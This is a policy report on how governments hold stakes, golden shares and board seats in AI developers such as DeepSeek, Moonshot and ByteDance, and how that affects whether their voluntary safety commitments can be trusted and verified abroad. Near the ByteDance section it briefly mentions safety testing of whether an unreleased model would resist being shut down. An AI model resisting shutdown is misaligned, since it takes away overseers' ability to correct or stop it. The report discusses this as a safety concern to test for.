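# State Presence in AI Companies and the Verifiability of Their Safety Commitments

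## What states hold in AI companies and why it matters for safety promises

The Information reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first external funding round, which closed in June 2026. A national AI fund ended up with 0.28 percent of the company. According to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese company filings, the fund was reportedly the only outside investor with a vote.

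State investment in AI companies is recent. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) cites data from the firm PitchBook showing that government-linked investors joined fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. WireScreen looked at five leading Chinese developers of advanced models and found that none began as a state-owned company. State money came later, mostly through funds and partnerships, and in a different proportion at each company.

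These companies also make voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises about testing, safeguards or restraint that no law compels them to keep. A developer might promise to test each new model for dangerous knowledge of biology before release, or to hold a model back if the tests go badly. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of such commitments in December 2024. Anyone abroad who wants to rely on such a promise, or to write a treaty that covers the company, has to decide what difference it makes that a government holds shares or a board seat.

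### Four forms of state presence

State presence means any position a government or ruling party holds inside a company. It differs from regulation, which works from outside. A regulator writes rules for a whole class of companies, grants or refuses licences, and punishes violations. It learns about companies from their filings and its own inspections.

Governments can exert severe control over AI companies from outside. In late April 2026 China's top economic planning body told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to take American capital without clearance, Lazarus reported. American developers have faced similar pressure. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners because the Trump administration wanted a staggered release, and Anthropic briefly had to disable two models after the Commerce Department imposed export controls, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says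 OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). A developer with no state presence may therefore be far from independent of its government. A state presence adds a place inside a particular company, which can give the state early knowledge of the company's plans, a say before it decides, or a share of the proceeds.

The simplest form of state holding is ordinary equity. The state buys shares, directly or through a fund, and, unlike a regulator, gains when the company gains. A company is state-owned if the state controls it through majority or dominant equity; otherwise it is private, even if the state holds some of its shares. Equity usually brings votes in proportion, but not always. State investors such as China Mobile and China Telecom supplied about 27 percent of the money in DeepSeek's second round, in autumn 2026, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). They got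 no vote because their money went into a holding partnership, as 郑 (2026) explained in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The national AI fund has a vote but cannot outvote anybody. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, held 81.6 percent of the Chinese company in August 2026 by WireScreen's count, and had put up nearly half of the June money himself, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

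A golden share is a small state shareholding that carries special rights, such as a veto or a seat on the board. Chinese officials call it a "special management share". Its power depends on those rights and very little on its size. CFR's *How the Government Invests* notes that the American government took one in US Steel in June 2025, with a veto over major business decisions. A regulator normally needs a rule against a decision to stop it, but the holder of a veto can refuse without a rule or published reasons, and the refusal binds only that company. DeepSeek's fund looks more like an ordinary shareholder than the holder of a golden share, unless its investment came with undisclosed rights.

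A state director is a board member who is appointed by, or answers to, a government or state-owned shareholder. Directors read draft budgets and plans and vote on them. If management proposes cutting safety testing from eight weeks to two, a state director can know before the engineers do, while a regulator may learn of it only from the finished product, if at all. The role has a built-in conflict, because directors are generally expected under company law to serve the company, but a state director's career may depend on the state.

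Party committees are particular to China and a few other one-party states. In China, a party committee is an organisation of the Chinese Communist Party inside a company; smaller ones are called branches or cells. It needs no shares or board seat. It brings together the party members on the staff, who may include senior managers, and reports to party bodies outside the company. It deals with individuals through membership and party discipline, whereas a regulator deals with the company as a legal person through its lawyers and filings. WireScreen counted seven party members among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, several of them officials or laboratory directors, but their membership alone shows nothing about the committees in their workplaces.

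A company can have all four forms at once, or one that matters and three that do not. Asking whether it is private or state-owned is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave. WireScreen calls the question too crude and would instead ask who holds the economic interest and who holds the vote.

### Credible promises and verifiable promises

People often confuse whether a promise is credible with whether it is verifiable. A promise is credible if the promiser has reason to keep it even when breaking it would be advantageous, and verifiable if an outsider would probably detect a breach.

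A promise can be credible even when the people relying on it cannot verify it. Suppose a mountain guide tells her clients that she will test every anchor before anyone puts weight on it. The clients cannot tell a sound anchor from a bad one, and she could save an hour by skipping the tests. But she has a strong reason to keep her promise, because she is on the same rope and a bad anchor would endanger her too.

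A promise can be verifiable without being very credible. For example, a tenant who is about to emigrate for good might promise to pay the last month's rent after he has left. The landlord will know within a day whether the money came, but he also knows that he can do very little from another continent if it doesn't.

The two merits are connected, because detection gives a promiser a reason to keep the promise if somebody is able and willing to punish a breach. Arms control relies heavily on that connection, which is why a treaty on AI would need a verifier, someone who checks compliance on behalf of another state or an international body. But a promiser can have other reasons, as the guide does, and as a company might if its owners would themselves suffer from an accident.

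AI developers' safety commitments are hard to verify even when no state is involved. Outsiders can test a released model, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the company ran the tests it promised before release, or what it has trained and not released. They therefore have to rely largely on the company's credibility, which depends on who owns and directs it.

### Two questions about a state inside the company

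Does a state's presence in an AI company make the company more likely to keep a safety promise, and does it make a breach harder for foreigners to detect?

There is a decent case that a state's presence in an AI company makes the company more likely to keep its safety promises. If a model does great damage, private shareholders can lose no more than their investment. A government has to deal with the damage at home, in front of its own public, so it has a reason for caution that an investment fund lacks. It can also act on that reason, because its representative in the boardroom hears of shortcuts early and the state has the power to punish the company for them.

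Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes the opposite case in The Wire China, arguing that a government with a stake in an AI lab has a conflict of interest. She writes that it "may think twice before intervening aggressively against the company", including on safety grounds. She adds that such companies might become too big to fail, which would weaken the threat of ruin as a deterrent to bad behaviour. A state may also invest for reasons unrelated to safety. Zhang thinks China's national AI fund approached DeepSeek partly to fit its models to Chinese chips and the rest of the domestic supply chain. A shareholder with that aim will press for models that run well on Huawei's hardware, but the investment doesn't show whether it will also press for slower and more careful releases.

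A state's position in an AI company could also make violations harder to detect. A foreign verifier needs visas, access to buildings and records, and staff who feel free to talk. The host government controls or influences all of these whether or not it owns a share of the company. If it has a position inside the company, it also knows what there is to find and would lose money as well as reputation in a scandal. The national authority that receives inspectors under a treaty is part of the same government.

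State presence in a company can sometimes help foreigners verify its safety commitments. State directors and shareholders leave records, and a government with people inside a company cannot easily plead ignorance of what happened there. If the government sincerely wants an agreement to work, it can grant access that a private company would refuse. But this help lasts only as long as the government wants the agreement to work, and foreigners cannot directly check whether it does.

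A calculation with invented numbers shows how the answers can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a company would gain 100 by breaking a promise. If its own government found out and objected, it would impose a loss of 200; foreign governments and customers would impose a loss of 100. The company breaks the promise if it expects to lose less than it would gain.

| Situation | Expected loss at home | Expected loss abroad | Total | What the company does |
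|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state presence | 20% chance × 200 = 40 | 40% chance × 100 = 40 | 80 | Breaks the promise |
| State inside, and it wants the promise kept | 70% chance × 200 = 140 | 10% chance × 100 = 10 | 150 | Keeps it |
| State inside, and it wants or tolerates the breach | 0 | 10% chance × 100 = 10 | 10 | Breaks it |

If no state has a presence in the company, the company cheats and foreigners have a fair chance of catching it. If the home government has a presence, it sees more of what the company does and foreigners see less. When that government wants the promise kept, the company keeps it, so the promise becomes more credible but harder for foreigners to verify. When the government prefers a breach, the company cheats and foreigners miss it nine times in ten. The two cases look nearly the same from abroad because foreigners usually see no breach in either, so they have to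 rely on their judgement of whether the government wants this particular promise kept at this particular time.

The arithmetic leaves out a lot, including the fact that governments change their minds. A state that holds a few shares may also have negligible influence, in which case the top row still applies. Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the state is a single actor with a single goal, which is inaccurate for China.

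### The party-state in outline

The Chinese Communist Party directs the government at every level, so a province's party secretary outranks its governor. The party decides who becomes a minister, a senior judge or the head of a major state-owned company. Regulators also answer to the party. Companies must register their public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is the party's central body for internet affairs under a second name.

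In many countries, a foreigner with doubts about a state-backed company could hope that the state shareholder, the regulator and the courts would check one another to some degree. In China, all three ultimately answer to the party leadership. Regulators there can still be strict with a company in which the state holds shares, and they have been very hard on some of the country's largest technology companies. But if the leadership has decided to protect a company, no domestic body has the authority to overrule that decision.

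Central and local governments have different interests in AI companies. The central leadership cares about political control and national strength in technology. A city government wants tax revenue, jobs and a famous local company, all of which can help its officials' careers. Both can hold stakes in the same developer. WireScreen traced the funds behind Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, to eighteen government bodies that together held 18.1 percent. The national pension fund held 7.4 percent, the finance bureau of Shenzhen 2.7 percent and the city government of Yangzhou, 900 kilometres away, 1 percent. The pension fund and Yangzhou probably don't share a view on how long Moonshot should test a model before release, and they may not have one. A safety rule from the central government may conflict with a local owner's preference for an early stock-market listing. Such divisions make it harder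 for the state to enforce a safety promise, but they also make it harder to hide a breach from a verifier.

### American stakes

The United States has been buying into companies too. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts thirty deals involving ownership that the US government has announced since January 2025. They are worth $26.7 billion and include a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) notes that the government publishes no consolidated list of these deals.

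Intel makes chips and does not compete to build the most advanced models, but the idea of government ownership has reached companies that do. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (July 2026) described very preliminary talks about giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI, with the hope that other developers would follow. The stated purpose was to let the public share in the wealth from AI, which differs from the Chinese aim of steering a supply chain. Axios pointed out that the government would nonetheless have a financial interest when it weighed whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. American courts, legislators and newspapers have far more room to object than their Chinese counterparts, but an official in Beijing judging OpenAI's safety promises would still want to know how much the US government stood to lose from a delay.

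## Finding out what the state owns and who votes

China has a public register of company shareholders, so an outsider can learn a good deal about what the state owns in a Chinese AI developer. They can identify the legal entity, look up its direct shareholders, and trace each fund among them to its own owners. The tracing is mostly clerical work. Voting and contractual rights require a separate search, which often ends without an answer because shareholders keep their agreements private.

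### From the brand to the final owners

DeepSeek is a brand name, and the company that issues the shares is Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., founded in July 2023. WireScreen warns that a company's legal name often has no connection with its brand. Every Chinese company has an 18-character code (91110108MACG2KBH8F for Moonshot AI's Beijing company), and searching by code avoids confusion over translated names.

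A developer can also spread its work over several companies. DeepSeek's Hangzhou company had 46 people on its social-insurance rolls in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026). That is few for a leading developer, so other staff may work for a sister company. Anyone relying on a safety promise needs to know which company made it and which one trains the models, because the state may hold shares in one but not the other.

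The direct register lists a single company's shareholders and how much capital each has subscribed. Commercial services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha republish the official entries. According to DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*, DeepSeek's register in November 2026 included Liang Wenfeng, a partnership in Ningbo, two partnerships for outside investors, and the national AI fund.

Most state money is invested indirectly. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how it reaches start-ups through national funds, local investment companies, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds. Among the 2025 commitments to Chinese private equity that the data firm Zerone tracked, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital, according to figures Chen cites. A search that goes back far enough will therefore find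 some state money behind almost any Chinese start-up, so the size of the stake and the rights attached to it are much more informative than the mere presence of state money.

Look-through ownership is a final owner's economic share of a company, found by following funds and partnerships back to whoever owns them. To calculate it, multiply the holdings along each chain and then add up the chains:

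Look-through share = (holding × holding × … along the first chain) + (holding × holding × … along the second chain) + …

Suppose a fund holds 11.8 percent of a developer, and a city government holds 20 percent of the fund. The city's share of the developer through the fund is 0.118 × 0.20 = 0.0236, or 2.36 percent. If the city also owns half of a property company that holds 3 percent of the same developer, that adds 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent, for a total of 3.86 percent. Someone who knows that the city invested in the fund, but not how much, can say only that its share through the fund is between zero and 11.8 percent.

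Listed investors sometimes reveal missing details about a company's ownership, because stock exchanges make them disclose large investments. In July 2026 the luggage maker Anhui Korrun disclosed that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). That price values the whole company at about 351 billion yuan, a figure DeepSeek had not published.

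### Why votes need a separate search

A look-through share measures an owner's claim on a company's profits, but it can be a very poor guide to who controls the company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government owns 51 percent of one company, which owns 51 percent of a second, which owns 51 percent of an AI developer. The government's look-through share of the developer is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 percent. But because each stake is a majority, the government can still control the developer.

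Limited partnerships usually produce the opposite error. A general partner runs the partnership and votes the shares it holds, while the limited partners put in money and share the profits. A city that holds 20 percent of a fund as a limited partner normally gets 20 percent of the gains but no say over the companies the fund invests in.

DeepSeek's second-round investors are limited partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership that owns 17.265 percent of the company. The partnership's general partner contributed 0.0001 percent of the capital but controls the entire stake. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* that Liang owns 99 percent of the general partner.

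Even a complete account of votes can leave out rights that a shareholder holds by contract. A shareholder with 1 percent might be able to veto a sale, appoint a director, send an observer to board meetings, demand technical information or make the founder buy back its shares. These rights may be set out in the company's articles of association, the shareholders' agreement or, if the company has listed, its prospectus, which is usually the only one of the three that outsiders can read.

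### Five developers in August 2026

WireScreen applied the look-through method to five developers, using records from 6 August 2026.

| Developer | State's economic share | Who controls the company | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28%, held by the national AI fund | Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6% | The terms of the fund's investment |
| Moonshot AI | 18.1%, spread over eighteen government bodies | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of the Beijing company | Who owns the parent company abroad |
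| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | Any special rights of state holders |
| MiniMax | No figure | Yan Junjie, with 72.1% of the votes when it listed | The size of any state holding |
| StepFun | No figure, though state investors joined in January 2026 | Unclear | A current register |

Moonshot's entry depends heavily on what counts as a "government body". WireScreen found none among the company's thirteen direct shareholders, but this does not rule out state investors. In May 2026 Yicai Global (2026) reported that several state-owned enterprises had appeared on Moonshot's shareholder list. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, named China Mobile, the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund and a fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group. These accounts are compatible with WireScreen's if it uses the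 term only for ministries, finance bureaus and similar offices. It does record state enterprises separately. Some of the new investors may also have bought into a different company in the group.

WireScreen sells ownership data, so it benefits commercially if people believe that registers conceal a lot, and most of its percentages are its own calculations. The figures for Zhipu and MiniMax are easier to check because both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish prospectuses. WireScreen attributes Zhipu's 4.9 and 3.5 percent to the prospectus in one passage, but elsewhere it describes every figure in its company table except the 30.2 percent as its own calculation. Zhipu's figures are therefore best treated as provisional until someone has matched them to the prospectus. The state's share also depends on whether Tsinghua, a public university, counts as part of the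 state. Including it brings the state's share of Zhipu to 8.4 percent.

At MiniMax, voting rules matter much more than ownership. After a share sale in July 2026, Yan's vehicles held 22.7 percent of the shares, but his shares carry extra votes. Hong Kong allows founders of such companies up to ten votes per share. At that ratio, he would have about 75 percent of the votes, close to the 72.1 percent that WireScreen gives for the time of listing. Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder with 12.6 percent of the shares, could not outvote him, and neither could a state investor with a stake of that size. Readers can check the prospectus for the actual ratio and for any special rights held by state shareholders. A blank in WireScreen's state column does not prove that the state holds no stake.

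WireScreen's copy of the StepFun register was out of date when WireScreen published. It listed 99 percent of the company under the controlling holding, but StepFun had filed it before converting to a joint-stock company in April 2026. Shanghai state investment vehicles, the insurer China Life and Pudong Venture Capital had all joined the January funding round, but nobody can calculate their shares from the old register.

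### DeepSeek's two rounds

Liang led DeepSeek's first funding round, as Jiang reported, although before it closed in June 2026 there was speculation that the state's main semiconductor fund would lead it. The state invested through the national AI fund, which dates from January 2025 and has about 60 billion yuan, nearly all of it from the third of the state's semiconductor funds. The AI fund put in about 980 million yuan, according to 郑, or roughly 2 percent of the round. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) noted that the fund appeared under its own name on DeepSeek's register of direct shareholders in July. The other outside investors went in through a partnership that Liang manages.

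The second round was about twice as large and brought in much more state money. In October 2026, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put it at nearly $16 billion and described some of the investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Reports in yuan usually put the round at 105.5 billion and the company's value afterwards at 615.5 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed either number, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) pointed out that the registry filing does not include the amount raised.

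It is easy to misread the state's reported 27 percent of this money as 27 percent of DeepSeek. The register allows a better estimate, because 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists each partner's share of Hangzhou Chengyan:

| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership |
|---|---|
| China Mobile's investment company | 7.65% |
| CITIC Securities' investment company | 7.65% |
| A fund linked to China Life | 4.78% |
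| China Telecom | 2.87% |
| Two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.91% |
| Total | 24.87% |

These investors hold 24.87 percent of the partnership, which owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek, so their share of the company is about 4.3 percent. The national AI fund's direct stake brings the total to about 4.7 percent. The press figures give nearly the same total, since 27 percent of 105.5 billion yuan is 28.5 billion, which is 4.6 percent of 615.5 billion.

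The estimate could be too high or too low. It treats CITIC Securities and China Telecom as wholly state-owned, but both have private shareholders, so a full look-through calculation would also multiply by the state's share of each. It also leaves out state money inside the private funds. By 杨's count, one of those funds, run by Monolith, has thirteen listed companies among its investors, and any of them may have state shareholders.

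The national AI fund seems to have bought more shares as well. DeepSeek's registered capital, a nominal sum that determines each holder's percentage, rose by 3,471,211 yuan, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Hangzhou Chengyan took 3,438,974 yuan of the increase, by the figures in 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), so another buyer must have taken the remaining 32,237 yuan. If the fund was that buyer, its stake rose from 0.28 to 0.39 percent, the figure in Nexithon Technologies' *DeepSeek Closed a $15 Billion Round and Still Rations Tokens* (2026). If the fund had bought nothing, the new shares would have diluted its stake to 0.23 percent. At the round's price, the remaining shares would have cost a little under 1 billion yuan, about what the fund paid the first time.

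Between August and November, the state's economic share of DeepSeek rose from 0.28 to about 4.7 percent, while its known share of the votes rose only from 0.28 to about 0.39 percent. The new state investors seem to have had little bargaining power. People close to the deal told 杨 that requests for better terms had achieved almost nothing and that investors received little information about the company. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

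### What is not public about the state fund's rights

The national AI fund's investment agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know whether the fund can appoint a director or an observer, veto a decision, see safety test results or sell its shares back. Liang's votes far outweigh the fund's ordinary votes, but a single veto clause would give the fund real power without changing the size of its stake.

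The fund may care more about information than votes. Chinese company law lets every direct shareholder in a limited company read its board resolutions and financial reports, however small their stake. Investors in Liang's partnerships are not direct shareholders of DeepSeek and probably lack that right. This would be a sensible reason for the state to insist on a direct holding, though nobody involved has said it was the reason.

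Even simpler terms are uncertain. Nexithon Technologies found one account in which second-round investors must keep their stakes for seven years, plus five more after a stock-market listing, and another in which they must keep them for five years. More may come out if DeepSeek files a prospectus for a Shanghai listing, which it reportedly plans to do by the end of 2026. A prospectus normally covers the main shareholders and any special rights that survive the listing.

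DeepSeek probably knows much more about its owners than the public does. It made fund managers disclose their own investors at every level and rejected some of them, according to a Chinese press report that Nexithon Technologies cites. A foreign government negotiating an agreement could ask for those disclosures, which would be quicker and more reliable than tracing the owners through filings.

### How the figures mislead

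Many developers have had a parent company in the Cayman Islands, with a Hong Kong company beneath it and the Chinese operating company at the bottom. The parent files nothing in China, so Chinese filings don't show its shareholders, who generally become public only if it lists. The state's 18.1 percent share of Moonshot therefore covers only the Beijing company. The state's share of the whole group could be much smaller if most of the value belongs to investors in the parent, or larger if state investors have also bought shares abroad. Press estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot run from the mid-teens to 36 percent, WireScreen notes, and the company has confirmed none of them. This gap in the filings is shrinking because regulators have been pressing companies to move their ownership to China. StepFun dismantled its foreign structure in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering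 doing the same.

State stakes may sit in a subsidiary, as the golden shares at ByteDance and Alibaba do, so a reader who checks only the parent's register would miss them. Finding them requires repeating the search for every subsidiary that holds an important licence, employs the researchers or runs the models.

Ownership totals can also mislead by including pension money. The national pension fund, which invests to pay for future pensions, holds 7.4 of the state's 18.1 percent of Moonshot, and counting that as control would be a stretch. Without it, the state's share is 10.7 percent. But WireScreen's total leaves out state enterprises (4.5 percent), government guidance funds (3.6 percent) and state-linked insurers (1.8 percent). WireScreen does not add state enterprises and guidance funds together, presumably because the same money can appear in more than one category. If nothing overlapped,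 the total would be 28 percent. Someone could therefore use the same records to call Moonshot 11 percent or 28 percent state-owned, and neither figure measures the state's share of the votes.

Registers also go out of date quickly. Liang's share of DeepSeek fell from 81.6 percent in August to about 67.4 percent in November, according to IT之家, because the company issued new shares to others. News of the second round's investors came out in October, but the register did not change until 17 November. An inspector who relied on it in early November would have put the state's share at 0.28 percent and missed China Mobile, China Telecom and the other second-round investors.

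## What golden shares and state directors can do

The terms of golden shares are rarely public, but the charter of one ByteDance subsidiary reached the press and gives the fullest picture of what a Chinese golden share can contain.

### From British privatisations to Chinese media companies

Golden shares became common in Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government sold off state companies but did not want foreigners to take over the sensitive ones. The government kept a single share in each, usually with a face value of £1, which meant the company could not change certain clauses of its articles without the government's consent. Often one of these clauses barred any investor from holding more than 15 percent of the company. The government could therefore leave the profits and daily management of a company such as Rolls-Royce to private shareholders and still block a takeover.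 It could also waive its rights, as it did in 1989 with the carmaker Jaguar, which Ford then bought.

Britain still uses golden shares. According to Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026), the government took one in Royal Mail when the Czech-based EP Group bought the company in April 2025. The government can veto a move of Royal Mail's headquarters or tax residence. Yin Ranran, a lawyer who specialises in foreign investment reviews, told the magazine that such rights also give regulators access to sensitive information.

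The Chinese state has used special management shares since 2015 to influence private news and content companies, according to a Financial Times report that the NZ Herald republished in January 2023. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups taking these shares to demand at least 1 percent of the company, a board seat and the right to review content. China was buying influence over companies it had never owned, mostly over what they published, whereas the British government had mostly wanted to keep unwelcome buyers out of companies it used to own.

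### The ByteDance charter

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin, and trains the AI models behind the Doubao chatbot. In April 2021 three state groups paid 2 million yuan for 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the company's main Chinese subsidiary. One of the three was a fund connected to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They invested through WangTouZhongWen, which gained the right to nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary.

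At that price the whole subsidiary would be worth 200 million yuan, or about $30 million, when investors valued the group at well over $100 billion. A Chinese company that holds a group's licences may have little claim on the group's profits, so the low price does not prove coercion. But the state groups are very unlikely to have bought the shares for the dividends.

The charter and bylaws, which the Financial Times saw, give Wu a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The board has to meet at least once a quarter and whenever Wu proposes a meeting. The other two directors can outvote him on some issues.

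The other directors cannot outvote Wu on the choice of editor in chief, who acts as chief censor at a Chinese internet company. The Financial Times describes Wu as having the right to appoint the editor, but the clause it quotes only requires that he, as WangTouZhongWen's director, approve any appointment or dismissal. He can therefore reject any candidate and protect an editor whom the other directors want to dismiss, but he cannot install his own candidate if they refuse. Wu also has the right to chair the subsidiary's "content safety committee" or to appoint its chair. These powers give him something close to control over content, though he has only one of three votes on most other business.

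ByteDance said that the subsidiary held the licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao and had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". In 2022 its executives renamed the subsidiary Douyin Information Service to distance Wu from the group's products abroad. At a congressional hearing in March 2023, The Wire China reported, Representative Dan Crenshaw argued that the Chinese government held golden shares in TikTok's parent company. According to the documents, the share is in a subsidiary, not the parent. But placing the share in a subsidiary limits only Wu's formal powers. He can raise the group's other business at any time with its executives, who have good reason to listen to an official from their regulator.

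### Weibo, Alibaba and the choice of shareholder

Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, sold 1 percent of its subsidiary Beijing Weimeng Technology to a state enterprise. The buyer can appoint one of three directors and veto certain matters, according to Kim's August 2021 article *"Securing Shares and Appointing Directors"... China Directly Intervenes in Internet Companies' Management*, which relays a report by The Wall Street Journal. The article does not list those matters, so it is unclear whether the veto covers every new product or little more than a change of the company's name.

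Even less is public about the state's stake in Alibaba. In January 2023 an entity under the CAC's investment fund bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site, Youku, and its web browser, UCWeb. The subsidiary also appointed a new director named Zhou Mo. A mid-level CAC official has the same name, but nobody confirmed they were the same person.

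Some companies tried to influence which state body got the share. Tencent pushed for a government entity from Shenzhen, its home city, to take the stake instead of the CAC's fund in Beijing. Executives at the video site Bilibili wanted a Shanghai entity. Beijing's state broadcaster took the state's 1 percent stake in a subsidiary of Kuaishou, another video company. Companies may expect a shareholder from their home city to be easier to deal with than the national regulator. An assessment of a golden share should therefore cover who holds it as well as what its clauses allow.

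### Which safety promises the rights could touch

A golden share can carry nearly any right. The known examples come from media, steel and postal services, but similar clauses in an AI developer's charter could affect its safety commitments.

| Right | Known example | What it could affect at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over listed decisions | Plant closures at US Steel | Releasing a model, or giving foreigners access to it |
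| Veto over relocation | Royal Mail's headquarters | Moving researchers or computers to a country with stricter inspections |
| Approval of senior staff | ByteDance's editor in chief | Appointing or dismissing the head of safety |
| Board seat | ByteDance and Weibo | Early knowledge of budgets, launch dates and test results |
| Content review | China's 2016 advice to state groups | What a chatbot may tell its users |

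A veto lets the state block a company's actions but not compel them. If a developer needed state consent to release a model, the state could hold it to a promise not to release one that had failed its tests. The state could not use the veto to force the company to run those tests, although it might refuse consent until the company did.

A veto over disclosure could leave a company unable to keep its promise. Suppose a developer promises a foreign institute thirty days to test each new model before release, but its articles of association require the state director's approval before it gives technical data to foreigners. If the director refuses, the company breaks its promise and can truthfully say it wanted to keep it. A foreign government can guard against this by asking the company to list every consent it needs to carry out a commitment and obtain them in advance.

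A state's right to approve dismissals would protect a head of safety whose warnings had delayed a profitable launch, since the founder could not fire her without the state's agreement. It would also give her a reason to please the state director, which might make her less frank with a foreign inspector.

The name of ByteDance's content safety committee is misleading in this context, because "content safety" in Chinese internet regulation mostly means keeping illegal and politically unacceptable material off a platform. This overlaps with AI safety in places, for example when a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb. But a committee can strictly control what users see without ever asking whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen or would resist being shut down.

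### Golden shares and AI developers

The state already has golden shares inside two groups that train leading AI models, Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance (Doubao). The known shares are in media subsidiaries, and their documented purpose is to control content. If ByteDance builds a chatbot into Douyin, Wu's powers probably cover what it tells users. Whether they also cover the training or testing of the underlying model depends on which company in the group employs the researchers and owns the model.

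It is less clear whether specialised developers such as Moonshot AI, Zhipu or StepFun have issued golden shares. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that Chinese government investments in AI companies often come with decision-making rights, but does not list them. The terms of the state fund's investment in DeepSeek are not public.

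Even for content, the public evidence mostly concerns rights and intentions. The ByteDance charter sets out what Wu may do, and the people who spoke about Alibaba explained what the regulator wanted, but neither source describes a particular decision that a state director changed. There is even less evidence on AI safety. Anyone who claims that a golden share has delayed or sped up the release of a dangerous model should be able to produce a board minute, a stock-exchange disclosure or a first-hand account.

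A lack of recorded vetoes would not prove that a government had never used its golden share to influence a company, because the threat of a veto can be enough. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that US Steel had dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned its chief executive that the administration would use its golden share. Had the newspaper not found out, a later search of the company's records might have turned up only a change of plan.

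### What a state director owes, learns and may disclose

Under the version of China's Company Law in force since July 2024, all directors, including those nominated by the state, owe the company duties of loyalty and diligence. Diligence means taking reasonable care in the company's best interests. A controlling shareholder that instructs a director to harm the company shares liability for the damage. This rule would rarely apply to the holder of a golden share, because a 1 percent stake does not normally make its holder a controlling shareholder.

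Under China's 2008 law on state-owned assets, the people who represent the state at shareholders' meetings vote as the state body that sent them instructs and report back to it. A state director, by contrast, is supposed to use independent judgement, but a company that needs the regulator's licences is unlikely to sue him for putting his career first.

A state director learns only what management puts before the board. At an AI developer, that might include a summary of safety tests, but the raw results would probably stay with the engineers. A director from a propaganda office may not know what to ask about the tests, and managers who want to hide a failed test from foreigners can also leave it out of the board papers. Directors also see only the papers of the company whose board they sit on, so the state director of a media subsidiary might never see one about model training.

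Two kinds of secrecy restrict what a state director can tell a foreign verifier. The Company Law forbids directors to disclose company secrets without authorisation, which the company can give. Only the state can authorise the disclosure of state secrets, and an official who sits on a board may know some that the other directors do not. If the verifier asked whether anyone had told the board to bring forward a launch, the state director might have to keep quiet about an instruction from his ministry, even if the company had freed all its directors to answer. He might also be forbidden to explain why he was keeping quiet. The verifier could therefore infer little about compliance from either his silence or his assurance that all was well.

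The director can pass information to the state much more easily. A company can object if he shares its secrets with the body that appointed him, but it would have trouble detecting this and more trouble preventing it. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, have held that a shareholder who places a representative on a board is generally entitled to the information the representative receives. If the US government appointed a director to one of these companies, its officials could expect to see much of what the board saw. American secrecy laws would bar that director from sharing classified information with a Chinese verifier.

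### American vetoes, stakes and proposals

The US government does not yet have a director or a golden share at any leading AI developer. It received its golden share in US Steel as a condition for approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026). The share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is closer to the British model than the Chinese one, since the government was mainly protecting a domestic industry from what a foreign owner might do.

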